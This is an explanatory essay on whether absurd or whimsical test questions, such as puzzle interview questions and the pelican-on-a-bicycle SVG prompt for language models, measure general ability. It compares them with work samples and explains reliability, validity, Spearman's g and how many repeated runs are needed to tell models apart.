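# Do absurd or unconventional test questions measure general ability? Evidence from job candidates and language models, compared with job-relevant tests

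## Odd questions, job-relevant tests and the terms for comparing them

An employer interviewing a software engineer asks, "Why are manhole covers round?" A programmer trying out a new language model types, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle." An SVG is a picture written as code that lists circles, lines and curves with their positions, which a web browser then draws. The engineer's job won't involve manhole covers, and few of the model's users need a picture like this, but both testers hope the response will reveal a broader ability, such as reasoning or inventiveness, that carries over to ordinary work.

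An odd question is an absurd, whimsical or puzzle-like test item with no evident link to the work the person or model will do. A job-relevant test takes its content from that work. Personnel psychologists can test which kind gives better information about a candidate, and most of their methods apply to language models with little change.

### From Shockley's stopwatch to the pelican

Puzzle interviews predate Microsoft, the company most people associate with them. Poundstone's *How Would You Move Mount Fuji?* (2003) opens with William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, timing a job candidate's answers to logic puzzles with a stopwatch in August 1957. Microsoft popularized the practice, according to Adam Barr, a former employee who reviewed the book for the website Slashdot. The question of why manhole covers are round became notorious in the 1990s through Microsoft's interviews, as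 Live Science's *Why are manhole covers round?* recounts, and within a few years banks, law firms and airlines were asking puzzles too. Some employers turned to puzzles because candidates had learned the "right" answers to conventional questions from career websites, as San Francisco State University explained in *Companies should use caution when using unpopular puzzle interviews* (2012). *The Guerrilla Guide to Interviewing* (Spolsky, 2000), a manual by a programmer who had learned his questions at Microsoft, put an "Impossible Question" third in the interview plan. His 2006 rewrite, *The Guerrilla Guide to Interviewing (version 3.0)* on Joel on Software, replaced it with a programming exercise. Google's head of personnel, Laszlo Bock, dismissed brainteasers in a New York Times interview, Bryant's *In Head-Hunting, Big Data May Not Be Such a Big Deal* (2013). Google scaled them back that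 year, Fortune (2022) reported, though its employees were still complaining about needlessly hard questions nine years later.

Odd questions were later used to test AI systems. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, noted that interviewers use estimation questions to bring out creative reasoning in people, and collected about 1,000 real questions and 10,000 synthetic ones to do the same for AI systems. The programmer Simon Willison introduced the pelican test in October 2024, when he gave the prompt to 16 models. He chose it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such drawing was in any model's training data (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). Employers a decade earlier had similarly wanted questions that nobody had rehearsed. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, July 2026) describes the test as a joke that had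 become one of the most famous informal benchmarks in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Willison (2026) was still using the test in November 2026, when he had Meta's model Muse Ember draw six pelicans, one for each setting of how long the model reasons.

### Four kinds of odd question

Some odd questions are puzzles with one right answer. Shockley asked a candidate how many matches a knockout tournament of 127 tennis players needs. The candidate replied at once that the answer is 126, because each match eliminates one player and 126 players have to go. Shockley then asked whether he had heard the puzzle before. In Poundstone's account, a Microsoft recruiter asked how many weighings it takes to find the one heavy ball among eight. Two are enough. The first compares three balls with three others. If they balance, the second compares the two left over.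 If one side sinks, the second compares two of the three balls on that side. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the best-known counterpart for models to a post on the social network Mastodon. It asks whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots the poster tried recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

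Estimation questions in interviews ask for a quantity that neither the candidate nor the interviewer knows. For the number of piano tuners in Seattle, Joel on Software gives an example of a candidate's guesses: a million people, one in a hundred with a piano, a tuning every two years, and 35 minutes per tuning. That comes to 5,000 tunings and roughly 2,900 hours a year, or work for one or two full-time tuners. The interviewer then asks about travel time between pianos, and judges the candidate mainly on the conversation. Researchers who put such questions to models instead score the distance from a reference answer, so a badly wrong answer scores poorly even if an interviewer might have given it good marks for method. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 estimation questions to 15 small and mid-sized open models.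 Depending on the model, a single answer fell within about a factor of three of the reference on 12 to 34% of the questions and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63%.

Open whimsical prompts have no right answer. One of Poundstone's examples asks the candidate to choose an American state to get rid of. Spolsky liked to ask candidates to design a spice rack for blind people. Nearly everyone put Braille on the bottles, usually on the lids. One candidate got the job by putting the spices in a drawer, because fingertips read Braille more comfortably on a flat surface. The pelican prompt is also of this kind. Viewers can agree that one drawing is better than another, but there is no correct drawing to check it against.

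The remaining kind of question has a false or meaningless premise, and the good response is to object. Few hiring questions clearly fit this description. One that arguably does is why a mirror reverses left and right but not up and down, since a mirror actually reverses front and back. Spolsky used a related test: he would wait for the candidate to say something plainly correct, argue against it for two minutes, and reject anyone who gave in. For language models, there are whole collections of such questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with added numbers that make them look like calculation problems. Arena, a site that compares models, describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from fields such as finance and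 medicine. Three model judges (language models that grade the output of other models) decide whether each response rejected the nonsense. The share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations.

The manhole question can be a puzzle or an open prompt, depending on how the interviewer treats it. Its stock answer is that a round cover cannot fall through its own hole because a circle is equally wide in every direction, whereas a square cover can drop through along the diagonal. But a candidate can also point out that round covers roll or that the shafts are round.

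These distinctions matter because evidence about one kind of question may not hold for another, and some kinds reward opposite habits. Spolsky wanted candidates to start estimating right away, even when they knew almost none of the facts. A model that answers a nonsense question just as readily fails it. Arena found that extended reasoning made several model families worse at detecting nonsense, and suggested that training models to solve whatever problem they are given may be the cause. Interviewers also distinguished between kinds of question. In a 2000 article, Spolsky recommended estimation questions but advised against brainteasers that depend on a sudden insight. Barr observed that Microsoft's interviewers cared about the method in design and estimation questions but only about the answer in logic puzzles. A finding that "brainteasers" do or do not work is therefore hard to use without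 knowing which brainteasers it covers and how the answers were marked.

### Job-relevant tests

The most direct alternative is the work sample, in which the candidate does a piece of the job. For example, a programmer might write a function, or a translator might translate a page. For a language model, a work sample might involve fixing a bug in a real program, followed by a check that the program runs. A job knowledge test covers facts and procedures the work requires, such as wiring rules for an electrician. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-based questions and use the same scoring guide. In Pomona College Magazine (2016), Bock recommended asking for an example of past work "exactly like the work you're going to do".

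Relevance depends on the job. In its guide to employment testing, the U.S. Department of Labor endorses a typing test for a secretary who types for much of the day but sees little value in the same test for one who seldom types. A test can also be partly relevant. Joel on Software has programmers write code on a whiteboard, without an editor or compiler, which resembles the job but isn't the same. Microsoft reserved its design questions for program managers, Barr explained, because their job was to design products. The spice rack question is therefore close to a work sample for a program manager, though it would be whimsical for an accountant.

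A test's resemblance to the work is not enough to show that it is job-related. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, judges whether a selection procedure is job-related by evidence that it measures behaviour consistently and job performance accurately. This standard applies to work samples as well as riddles.

### What a score can mean

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer general ability from this pattern. A single common factor, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. It summarizes how scores correlate but does not explain why. For language models, the parallel question is whether those that lead on one benchmark also lead on the rest.

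Reliability is how consistent a score remains when the test, the rater or the sample of answers changes. In an example from the U.S. Department of Labor, a score of 91 on a test with a standard error of two points means that the true score probably lies between 89 and 93. Puzzle interview scores can easily change with the rater. Barr described how easily an interviewer can judge the same performance favorably or unfavorably. The interviewer can excuse a candidate who needed hints because the problem was tough, or discount an immediate answer because the candidate must have seen the problem before. A consistent score can still be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked each model the same question about 350 times, and typically about nine-tenths of the variation in error came from the model's average error on the question, which all its attempts shared. Pooling thirty answers reduced the typical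 error by less than 2%.

Validity concerns what a consistent score can be used for. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of a particular quality. The U.S. Department of Labor gives the example of a bank that wants to test "numerical aptitude". Nobody can observe an aptitude directly, so the bank must show that the test measures it and that people who have more of it do better in the job. An employer who treats a clever answer to the manhole question as a sign of creativity needs the same evidence, since the answer might reflect something else. Poundstone suspected that solving a puzzle about Russian roulette in an interview depends as much on managing stress as on deduction.

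Criterion validity is the correlation between a test score and an outcome that matters, such as job performance. For a test of mechanical skill, researchers could compare millwrights' scores with how well they service machines. Two studies of how people feel about odd questions did not measure criterion validity, because neither compared candidates' answers with their later work. In *Why Are Manhole Covers Round?*, Wright, Sablynski and colleagues (2012) had 360 participants watch either a puzzle interview or one about past behaviour, and participants rated the puzzle interview lower. *Study reveals 'dark motives' behind brain teaser questions in job interviews* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that, among 736 participants, those willing to ask brainteasers were more narcissistic and more sadistic.

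### Reading a correlation

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1. It is calculated by expressing each candidate's test score and job performance as standard deviations above or below average, multiplying the two numbers for each candidate, and averaging the products. If high scorers tend to be high performers, the products are mostly positive and so is r. If r is zero, the score does not help in a straight-line prediction of performance.

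The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so a correlation of .3 accounts for 9% of the differences in performance. That is a weak basis for judging any one candidate, but it can still help an employer choose among many. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 67% of people in the top fifth of the test will perform above average, against 33% of those in the bottom fifth. On average, people in the top fifth will perform about 0.4 standard deviations better than the whole applicant pool. By the U.S. Department of Labor's rule of thumb, correlations from .21 to .35 are "likely to be useful", those below .11 are unlikely to be, and a single test rarely exceeds .40.

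A correlation is also less certain when it comes from fewer cases. A correlation of .3 is fairly precise among several hundred employees, but among 16 language models, the size of Willison's first batch, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.2 to .7.

Another complication is range restriction, the lowering of a correlation when only a narrow group is studied. An employer can observe the job performance only of the people it hired. Suppose a test correlates .3 with performance among all applicants and the firm hires the top fifth of scorers. Among those hired, the correlation falls to about .15 because the low scorers are missing from the comparison. A weak correlation among a company's employees may therefore understate how well the test predicts performance among all applicants.

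Finally, incremental validity is how much a test improves prediction beyond the tests already in use. In an invented example, a structured interview correlates .4 with job performance and an odd question correlates .3. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the best combination of them correlates .50 with performance, a substantial gain over the interview alone. If the scores correlate .5 because both draw on the same ability, the combination reaches only about .42. The odd question predicts performance equally well on its own in both cases, but in the second it would add almost no predictive accuracy for an employer who already uses the interview.

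## Stating what an odd question is meant to show

These correlations are of little use until the tester decides what the score should stand for. An interviewer who asks about manhole covers might want to know whether a candidate reasons well, whether she is inventive, or only whether she will be a good engineer. A question meant to measure reasoning or inventiveness needs construct validity, but one meant to predict her work needs only criterion validity, which it could have even if it had nothing to do with reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in the evaluation of language models, asks testers to state the intended interpretation, the population, the procedure and the decision at stake before they treat a gap in scores as a gap in ability.

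Many testers don't state what a question is meant to show. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observed that AI researchers tend to go from a broad concept to a test with little work on what the concept covers. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half the benchmarks in a review by Bean and colleagues had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. This omission is easy to miss with odd questions because their defenders make several claims at once.

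### What defenders say the questions reveal

One claim, which attracted both employers and Willison, is that nobody can answer a new question from memory. Christina Wodtke, a critic of odd prompts, illustrates why novelty matters in her essay *The Dancing Bear Problem*. She asked an AI system for a sketchnote, a page of notes that combines words and drawings, of the well-known book *Switch*. It did fine, but plenty of sketchnotes of that book were already online. When she tried an obscure academic paper of the kind she assigns to students, it failed completely. That paper was ordinary coursework, so a tester can get novelty from a fresh piece of real work, and the argument doesn't favour odd questions in particular. Even when novelty rules out recall, it doesn't show which ability produced the answer.

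Defenders also say that odd questions, such as the one about piano tuners, show how a candidate thinks. This claim depends partly on the interviewer, who has to judge from a few minutes of thinking aloud how well the candidate will think at work. The claim applies poorly to the pelican test, where the tester usually judges the finished picture.

An odd question can also be meant to show creativity, and an open prompt leaves more room for invention than a puzzle with one right answer. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, describes asking four models for a paragraph about someone who has been rationing the last ten thousand words of their life and has 47 left, with a newborn in their arms. He noticed that one model lost count of the words and another wrote wild metaphors at the expense of the story. A single mark for creativity would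 hide these differences in accuracy, coherence and style.

Mollick also asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane. He thinks that this test and the pelican test give a sense of a model's "world model", its grasp of how things relate to each other. The reasoning is plausible for a drawing in code. To put a pelican on a bicycle, a model has to write coordinates that place the body over the seat and the feet near the pedals. A model that had only learned what each looks like separately could draw both and still fail to put one on the other. But a bad drawing could also come from clumsy code, and a good one from practice at drawing, so the picture alone doesn't show whether the model understands riding.

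Mollick acknowledges that models answer differently each time, that a better prompt may produce a better result, and that the tester is relying on feelings. He considers this good enough for an individual getting to know a model, but tells organizations to run realistic tasks several times and have experts judge the results. His otter prompt also became too easy, so he switched to asking for documentary footage of a band's last concert before an incident with a swarm of otters. He still returned to otters in *Sign of the future*, when OpenAI released a new image model.

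### The indifference of the indicator

The best theoretical defence of odd questions comes from Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who proposed the general factor and labelled it *g*. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) argued that the content of a test does not matter in itself, a theorem he called the "indifference of the indicator". Any test indicates a person's *g* as well as any other if it correlates equally highly with *g*. On that condition, "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" measure the same thing as the highest feats of logic. He added that psychologists could, if it were worth the trouble, build grotesque-looking tests that correlated well with all the others.

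If this is right, a question about manhole covers could measure a programmer's general ability even though it has nothing to do with software, provided that the answers correlate highly with *g*. Somebody has to measure that correlation, and it is unlikely to be high for a single question. In Spearman's account, performance on any test depends partly on *g* and partly on a factor specific to that test. He thought teachers' impressions of intelligence could also measure *g* if they had a broad enough basis for *g* to outweigh the specific factors.

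The total score on many odd questions can measure general ability much better than one question does. Suppose each question correlates .3 with general ability, and the questions have nothing else in common. The total score on ten questions then correlates about .71 with general ability, and the total on forty about .89, because the effects of general ability add up while the influences specific to each question tend to cancel out. If *a* is the correlation for a single question, the total of *k* questions correlates a√k / √(1 + (k − 1)a²) with general ability. An interviewer who asks only about manhole covers has just one question, and doesn't know whether its correlation with general ability is .3 or zero.

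The calculation also assumes that general ability is the only ability the questions all test. Forty prompts to draw animals on vehicles would all test drawing as well, so the total score would partly measure drawing ability. Spearman used the term "group factor" for an ability common to some tests but not all. To reduce its effect on the total, a tester has to use different kinds of questions as well as more of them.

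Spearman's own results partly support the theorem. He and his collaborators gave eleven tests to 114 children aged about 12 or 13. After a correction for measurement error, drawing inferences correlated .74 with *g*, finding opposites .89, and judging whether statements were certain, likely, unlikely or "downright absurd" .92. He concluded that the kind of reasoning made surprisingly little difference. In other studies in the same book, telling apart slightly different metronome speeds correlated only .32 with *g*, and a test of opposites correlated only .37 in an investigation by Webb, compared with .89 among Spearman's schoolchildren. Nobody could have predicted these correlations by looking at the tests.

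The correlations also changed with the people tested. Scores on a sentence-completion test correlated .88 with *g* among schoolchildren. A separate study of university students, using what seemed to be a similar test, found a correlation of .53. Spearman suspected that part of the drop came from what psychologists now call range restriction. Applicants for an engineering job are also a selected group, so a correlation from the general population would probably overstate how well a puzzle measures their *g*.

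There is a separate dispute about what *g* is. *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the argument between Spearman and his critic Godfrey Thomson, quotes Thomson's view that the general factor was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Thomson thought that many intertwined causes produced the correlations between tests. If he was right, a ridiculous stunt could still rank people much as other tests do, and an employer could still use the ranking, but would have less reason to say that the stunt had revealed a single power of reasoning.

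Even a perfect measure of general ability would leave out much of what employers want. Spearman and a colleague compared test scores with the academic results of about a thousand students at University College London. Hardly any students did badly on the tests but well in their studies, while many did well on the tests but badly in their studies. Spearman found that most of this second group cared more for games or social gatherings than for academic work.

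### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell objected to inferring job performance from ability. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, quotes their complaint that psychologists used tests as "signs" of a predisposition when they should have collected "samples" of characteristic behaviour. Wernimont and Campbell reasoned that because past performance is the best predictor of future performance, an employer should search a candidate's work history for examples of what the job requires and, if there are none, set a work sample or simulation.

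The answer to an odd question is indirect evidence of job performance, because the employer has to infer an ability from the answer and then performance from the ability. Either inference can be wrong. In a work sample, the candidate does some of the actual work, so the employer has to assume only that she will do it similarly later. Ordinary exams can have the same weakness as odd questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) summarizes research by Alaa and colleagues in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict how well language models handled real clinical records.

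A test that resembles the job does not always predict performance well, though. Smith describes a 1971 study in which Inskeep tested sewing machine operators on three tasks almost identical to parts of their job. Scores on all three tasks had almost no correlation with the operators' piece-rate earnings (−.08 to −.02). Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance.

When a work sample predicts performance well, it may be because it lets separate aptitudes combine as they would on the job, because it shows the methods a candidate really uses, or just because it picks out people with experience. The last possibility is a problem for an employer that plans to train its recruits, because a good learner who has never done the work will look worse than a mediocre worker who has. Smith reports figures from a 1984 analysis that fit this concern. For entry-level jobs with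 training after hiring, a combination of ability tests predicted performance somewhat better than a job tryout did, with average correlations of .53 and .44. Those estimates are old, and *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) warns that later researchers revised such figures substantially.

An employer can solve part of the problem by testing how well people learn a sample of what the job requires. Reilly and Manese gave telephone switching repairers a course of about 40 to 60 hours, designed as a short version of the real six-month training. They scored the repairers on how long they took and how well they did on the lessons. This method works when the employer knows what people will have to learn. It is harder to use when the work is new, as it often is for language models, whose users keep finding tasks that nobody thought to sample. General ability then matters more to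 the decision, which is a reason to use a broad set of ability tests. Including an odd question in that set would still require evidence that it is useful.

Whether the pelican prompt is a sign or a sample depends on the job, as with the spice rack question. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) explains that designers use SVG for editable icons, illustrations and parts of software interfaces, so the prompt is a small sample of the work for someone who wants illustrations. For someone choosing a model to review contracts, it is a sign with a fairly distant connection to the work.

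### Dancing bears and missing context

Wodtke mainly objects to how people react to the answers. She compares many AI demonstrations to a circus bear shuffling on its hind legs, which audiences applaud for dancing at all. A strange prompt invites the same response because the tester is happy to get any answer. She proposes a "prima ballerina" test instead, in which the AI has to do something the tester needs, and do it well enough to meet that need. Her example is Tetris with fruit for pieces. It is "magical" as a quick prototype to see whether anyone likes the idea, but the code fails when someone tries to launch it as a product.

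This is a fair criticism of many demonstrations, but the fault is in how the answers are marked, and a tester can correct that. Willison, for example, complains about misshapen bicycle frames. Castillo had a model judge score 1,008 drawings of animals on vehicles, and it flagged a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of those with a bicycle. A tester can also be too easily pleased by real work, such as a first draft that reads smoothly but gets the facts wrong. Wodtke's advice to use one's actual work is sensible mainly because people tend to know what good work looks like in their own job, and few have a standard for judging drawings of pelicans.

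In *WAC* (2026), Benn Stancil, who writes about data and software, compares AI benchmarks to the logic puzzles and games of chess that companies once gave job candidates. The theory was that performance on these tests correlated with performance in the job. He thinks a bigger reason was that companies had little time with each candidate and could not think of anything better, and that people now accept AI benchmarks on similar grounds. He objects that a job depends on a particular company's tools, colleagues and habits, which no test includes. Somebody who knows the tools well, or is good at asking colleagues for help, might be terrible at the test and great at the job. The software company Linear therefore ends its hiring process with a paid trial of two to five days on a real project. AI agents now also have memories and access to internal tools, and Stancil doubts that a standard test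 can measure how useful they will be.

The objection is strong, but it counts against short job-relevant tests as well as odd questions. A two-hour coding exercise leaves out the company's colleagues and most of its tools. A test can also predict job performance without reproducing the job. Stancil himself notes that the medical school entrance exam is not an operating table. Missing context limits how accurate a prediction can be, and the size of that effect has to be measured. A company also can't give every applicant a week's trial, so it needs a quicker way to decide who gets one.

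Stancil would rate a new AI product by how much better it is than a general-purpose agent connected to the company's own tools, rather than by an absolute score. Baseball analysts similarly rate a player by how many more wins he brings than a readily available substitute would. This comparison helps a buyer choose a product, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether a drawing measures reasoning.

### Three claims about one pelican

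The pelican prompt can support at least three claims, each with different predictions. A score that measures a quality should correlate with other measures of that quality, and less with measures of other qualities. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to language models.

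| Claim about the drawing | What should follow if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It measures general ability | Among models released at about the same time, those that draw better pelicans also do better on tests with no drawing, such as mathematics or translation | Pelican quality goes with other drawing scores but not with the rest |
| It measures skill at drawing in code | Models that draw better pelicans also draw other subjects better, including scenes that depend on colour, number and position | The advantage disappears when the subject changes |
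| It measures creativity | Judges who don't know which model drew what find its work original over repeated attempts, and find its stories original too | The "original" touches are common to most models, or high marks just reflect accuracy |

The first claim had some informal support for a while. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, recalled that more useful models had mostly produced better drawings since his first batch. This evidence is weakened by the fact that models improved at nearly everything over the same period. Comparing models released together removes the effect of this general improvement. On 16 April 2026, Willison compared two models released that morning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on his laptop. Qwen drew the bicycle frame correctly and Opus did not, even on a second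 attempt at its highest reasoning setting. Willison very much doubted that Qwen was the more useful model, and concluded that the loose connection between drawing quality and usefulness no longer held.

One reversal can't settle that, because even if pelican quality and usefulness correlated at .7 and both followed a bell curve, about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of models would come out in the wrong order. The April pair is stronger evidence against the claim than a random pair would be, since Willison thought the two models were far apart in usefulness, but it is still only one pair. His drawings from Meta's Muse Ember in November 2026 raise a similar doubt about reasoning. Willison found that more reasoning did not reliably produce a better picture, and that the results were comparable to those of a Meta model 40 times the price. With one drawing per setting, luck could explain much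 of this.

The second claim is more modest and has better evidence. Castillo gave seven models 48 combinations of animal and vehicle, and those that drew good pelicans on bicycles also drew the other combinations well. He could not tell whether a developer had trained its model on SVG drawing in general. Such training would weaken the first claim, since it could raise pelican scores without improving anything else, but it would not weaken the second, because a model trained to draw is better at drawing. Still, drawing animals on vehicles is a narrow part of the skill. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader test, which scores whether a drawing has the right number of objects, with the right attributes and the right relations to each other. On its attribute scale, a drawing with recognizable objects but the wrong attributes gets 50 points out of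 100. The pelican prompt mostly tests one relation, riding, and involves no counting beyond a pair of wheels.

The second claim will probably be hard to separate from the first, judging by tests designed for particular abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Model rankings on two capability tests with different labels often agreed as closely as rankings on two with the same label. In some cases, tests with a similar format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept. A correlation between scores on pelican drawings and other drawings would therefore suggest a distinct drawing skill only if it were clearly higher than the correlation between scores on pelican drawings and, say, mathematics.

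Creativity is the hardest of the three to support. The unusual idea in the prompt, a pelican on a bicycle, was Willison's, so a model can show invention only in what it adds, and those additions can be habits. In Castillo's set, every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves. His judge rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, but not originality. Willison's marking mixed originality with drawing quality. In a follow-up to the April comparison, he asked for a flamingo on a unicycle and preferred Qwen's version, which had sunglasses and a bow tie, partly because of a code comment about the sunglasses. He called the Opus flamingo competent but slightly dull. Qwen's spokes were too long for the wheel, so a tester interested in creativity would have to score the sunglasses and the spokes separately.

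## Getting a score that can be repeated

A tester who scores the sunglasses and the spokes separately still has to check whether the scores can be repeated. Willison preferred Qwen's flamingo to the one from Opus, but another viewer might have disagreed, and he might have preferred Opus if he had seen a different pair of drawings. If a verdict changes that easily, it can't show which model draws better or is more inventive.

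Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between candidates. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the expected correlation between two equivalent measurements of the same people. If a recruiter scored candidates by rolling dice, the reliability would be 0, and the scores could correlate with reasoning or job performance only by chance.

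The score on a single odd question is especially subject to luck. The candidate may have heard a similar question before, may freeze, or may get a generous interviewer, and there is no second question to offset this. Luck also affects an hour-long programming exercise, but the exercise usually contains many separate decisions that an interviewer can mark.

### Marking an answer that can't be wrong

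Any two interviewers will agree that 126 is the right number of tennis matches, but they may score the same answer to the spice rack question differently. One might give a candidate credit for putting the jars in a drawer, while another might take off marks because a drawer isn't a rack.

Interviewers' agreement also depends on whether they heard the same conversation. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), combined 125 estimates covering 32,428 people. The average reliability was .74 when interviewers sat on a panel together and .44 when they met the candidate separately. A panel hears only one set of answers, so its agreement doesn't measure how much a candidate's answers vary between conversations. Two interviewers who give the same mark to one answer about manhole covers have shown that they mark alike, but the candidate might still earn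 a different mark in another interview.

Those figures are for employment interviews in general. An odd question with no agreed scoring method is unlikely to be more reliable, since even highly structured interviews were less reliable than the researchers expected when different people conducted them separately.

### What more questions can do

The usual remedy is to ask more questions. Spearman and another British psychologist, William Brown, separately published a formula in 1910 that predicts the benefit. If one question has reliability *r*, the total score on *k* comparable questions has reliability

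*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose one odd question has a reliability of .25. A test of four such questions has a reliability of 1 / 1.75, or .57, and a test of twelve has 3 / 3.75, or .80. Reaching .90 takes 27 questions. Reliability rises with length for the same reason the total's correlation with general ability does, which is that the accidents of individual questions partly cancel out.

The formula holds only if the accidents are independent, and in an interview they often aren't. If one interviewer asks all twelve questions and dislikes the candidate from the start, all twelve marks will be too low, and averaging won't correct them. Using more interviewers helps. By the same formula, averaging two separate interviews would raise the reliability from .44 to .61, and averaging four would raise it to .76. Twelve puzzles at five minutes each also take an hour, which the employer could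 have spent on a work sample.

### How unreliability hides a real connection

Poor reliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome). Employers usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors disagree too. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* put the average reliability of their overall ratings at .52.

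Suppose the quality behind an odd question correlates .50 with job performance, which would be a strong relationship. If the question has a reliability of .25 and the performance ratings have a reliability of .52, the observed correlation would be .50 × √(.25 × .52), or about .18. Even a perfect underlying correlation would be observed as only .36. Asking twelve such questions instead of one would raise the .18 to about .32.

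The figure of .52 may be too low. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found an average reliability of .65, with .57 for managers and .68 for other employees. Using .65 raises the result in the example only from .18 to .20, because most of the loss comes from the unreliability of scores on the question.

A weak correlation between a single puzzle and job performance can therefore mean either that the quality behind the puzzle has little to do with the job or that one puzzle measures that quality badly. The distinction matters less to an employer than to a researcher, because the employer has to hire on the score it has and so can't correct for errors in that score. It can reasonably correct for errors in supervisors' ratings, since it cares about performance rather than the ratings, and this raises the correlation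 in the example to .25.

### Confident impressions from random answers

Interviewers may not notice that their impressions are unreliable. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested this by having some interviewees answer at random. They paid 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's earlier average and were told that it was the best statistical predictor available.

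About a third of the interviewers could ask whatever they liked. The rest could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In half of these restricted interviews, the student answered truthfully throughout. In the other half, after a break in the middle, the student secretly began answering yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, the student would answer no to "Do you study at weekends?" and yes to "Do you study on weekends?"

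No interviewer exposed the trick. Interviewers rated whether the interview had given them valuable information on a four-point scale. Those who had received random answers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.00 after truthful answers to restricted questions and 3.12 after free conversation, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Across all the interviews, their predictions correlated only .31 with the grades the students went on to get, while the students' earlier grade average alone correlated .65. Most of the interviewers also made a prediction for a student they had not met, and those predictions correlated .61, so the interview had apparently distracted them from the earlier average.

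In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. They again thought they had learned as much from random answers as from genuine ones. When the experimenters revealed that half of the recordings were random, the students still judged 19 of the 32 random ones they had seen to be genuine. The interviews neither helped nor harmed their predictions (.28 with an interview, .26 without). In a third study, 169 students read about the methods and ranked them by how much they would help, and 57% ranked a random interview above no interview.

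The harm to accuracy is less certain than the result about confidence, which appeared in both prediction studies. The harm appeared in only one, the interviewers were students, and all the outcomes came from 15 semester averages. Although the experiment involved no odd questions, it weakens the claim that a conversation about piano tuners shows how a candidate thinks, because an interviewer could easily feel they had seen this after learning nothing. Dana and colleagues also describe a candidate who had been given the wrong time and believed she was early. Her interviewers thought she was 25 minutes late, and one was impressed by how composed she was.

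### Running the same prompt again

Testers can study how chance affects scores more easily in language models than in people. A candidate can see the manhole question fresh only once, but a model with no memory of earlier conversations can do so as often as the tester likes. Its answers will differ between attempts because models usually choose each word or part of a word at random, favoring the more probable ones.

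Suppose one model draws a properly connected bicycle in 60% of its attempts and another does so in 40%. A tester asks each for one drawing. The better model wins if it succeeds and the other fails, which happens 36% of the time (.6 × .6). The worse model wins 16% of the time (.4 × .4), and the remaining 48% of comparisons are ties. With five drawings from each model, ties fall to 20%, but the worse model still scores higher 17% of the time. That falls to about 7% with 20 drawings each and 2% with 50.

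Real differences between models can take even more attempts to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeatedly asked AI agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each agent combined a model with software that let it edit files and run code. The researchers ran six such combinations 52 times each and scored the results on a million flights the agents had not seen. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. They estimated that distinguishing the combinations would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program. Asking for several pelicans and keeping the best is likewise a good way to get a nice one, but three pelicans per model are a poor basis for a ranking.

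A total score over many tasks varies less than the result on any one of them, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 16 of the cases on some runs and failed them on others. A tester who relied on just one of those 16 cases would have got different results from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

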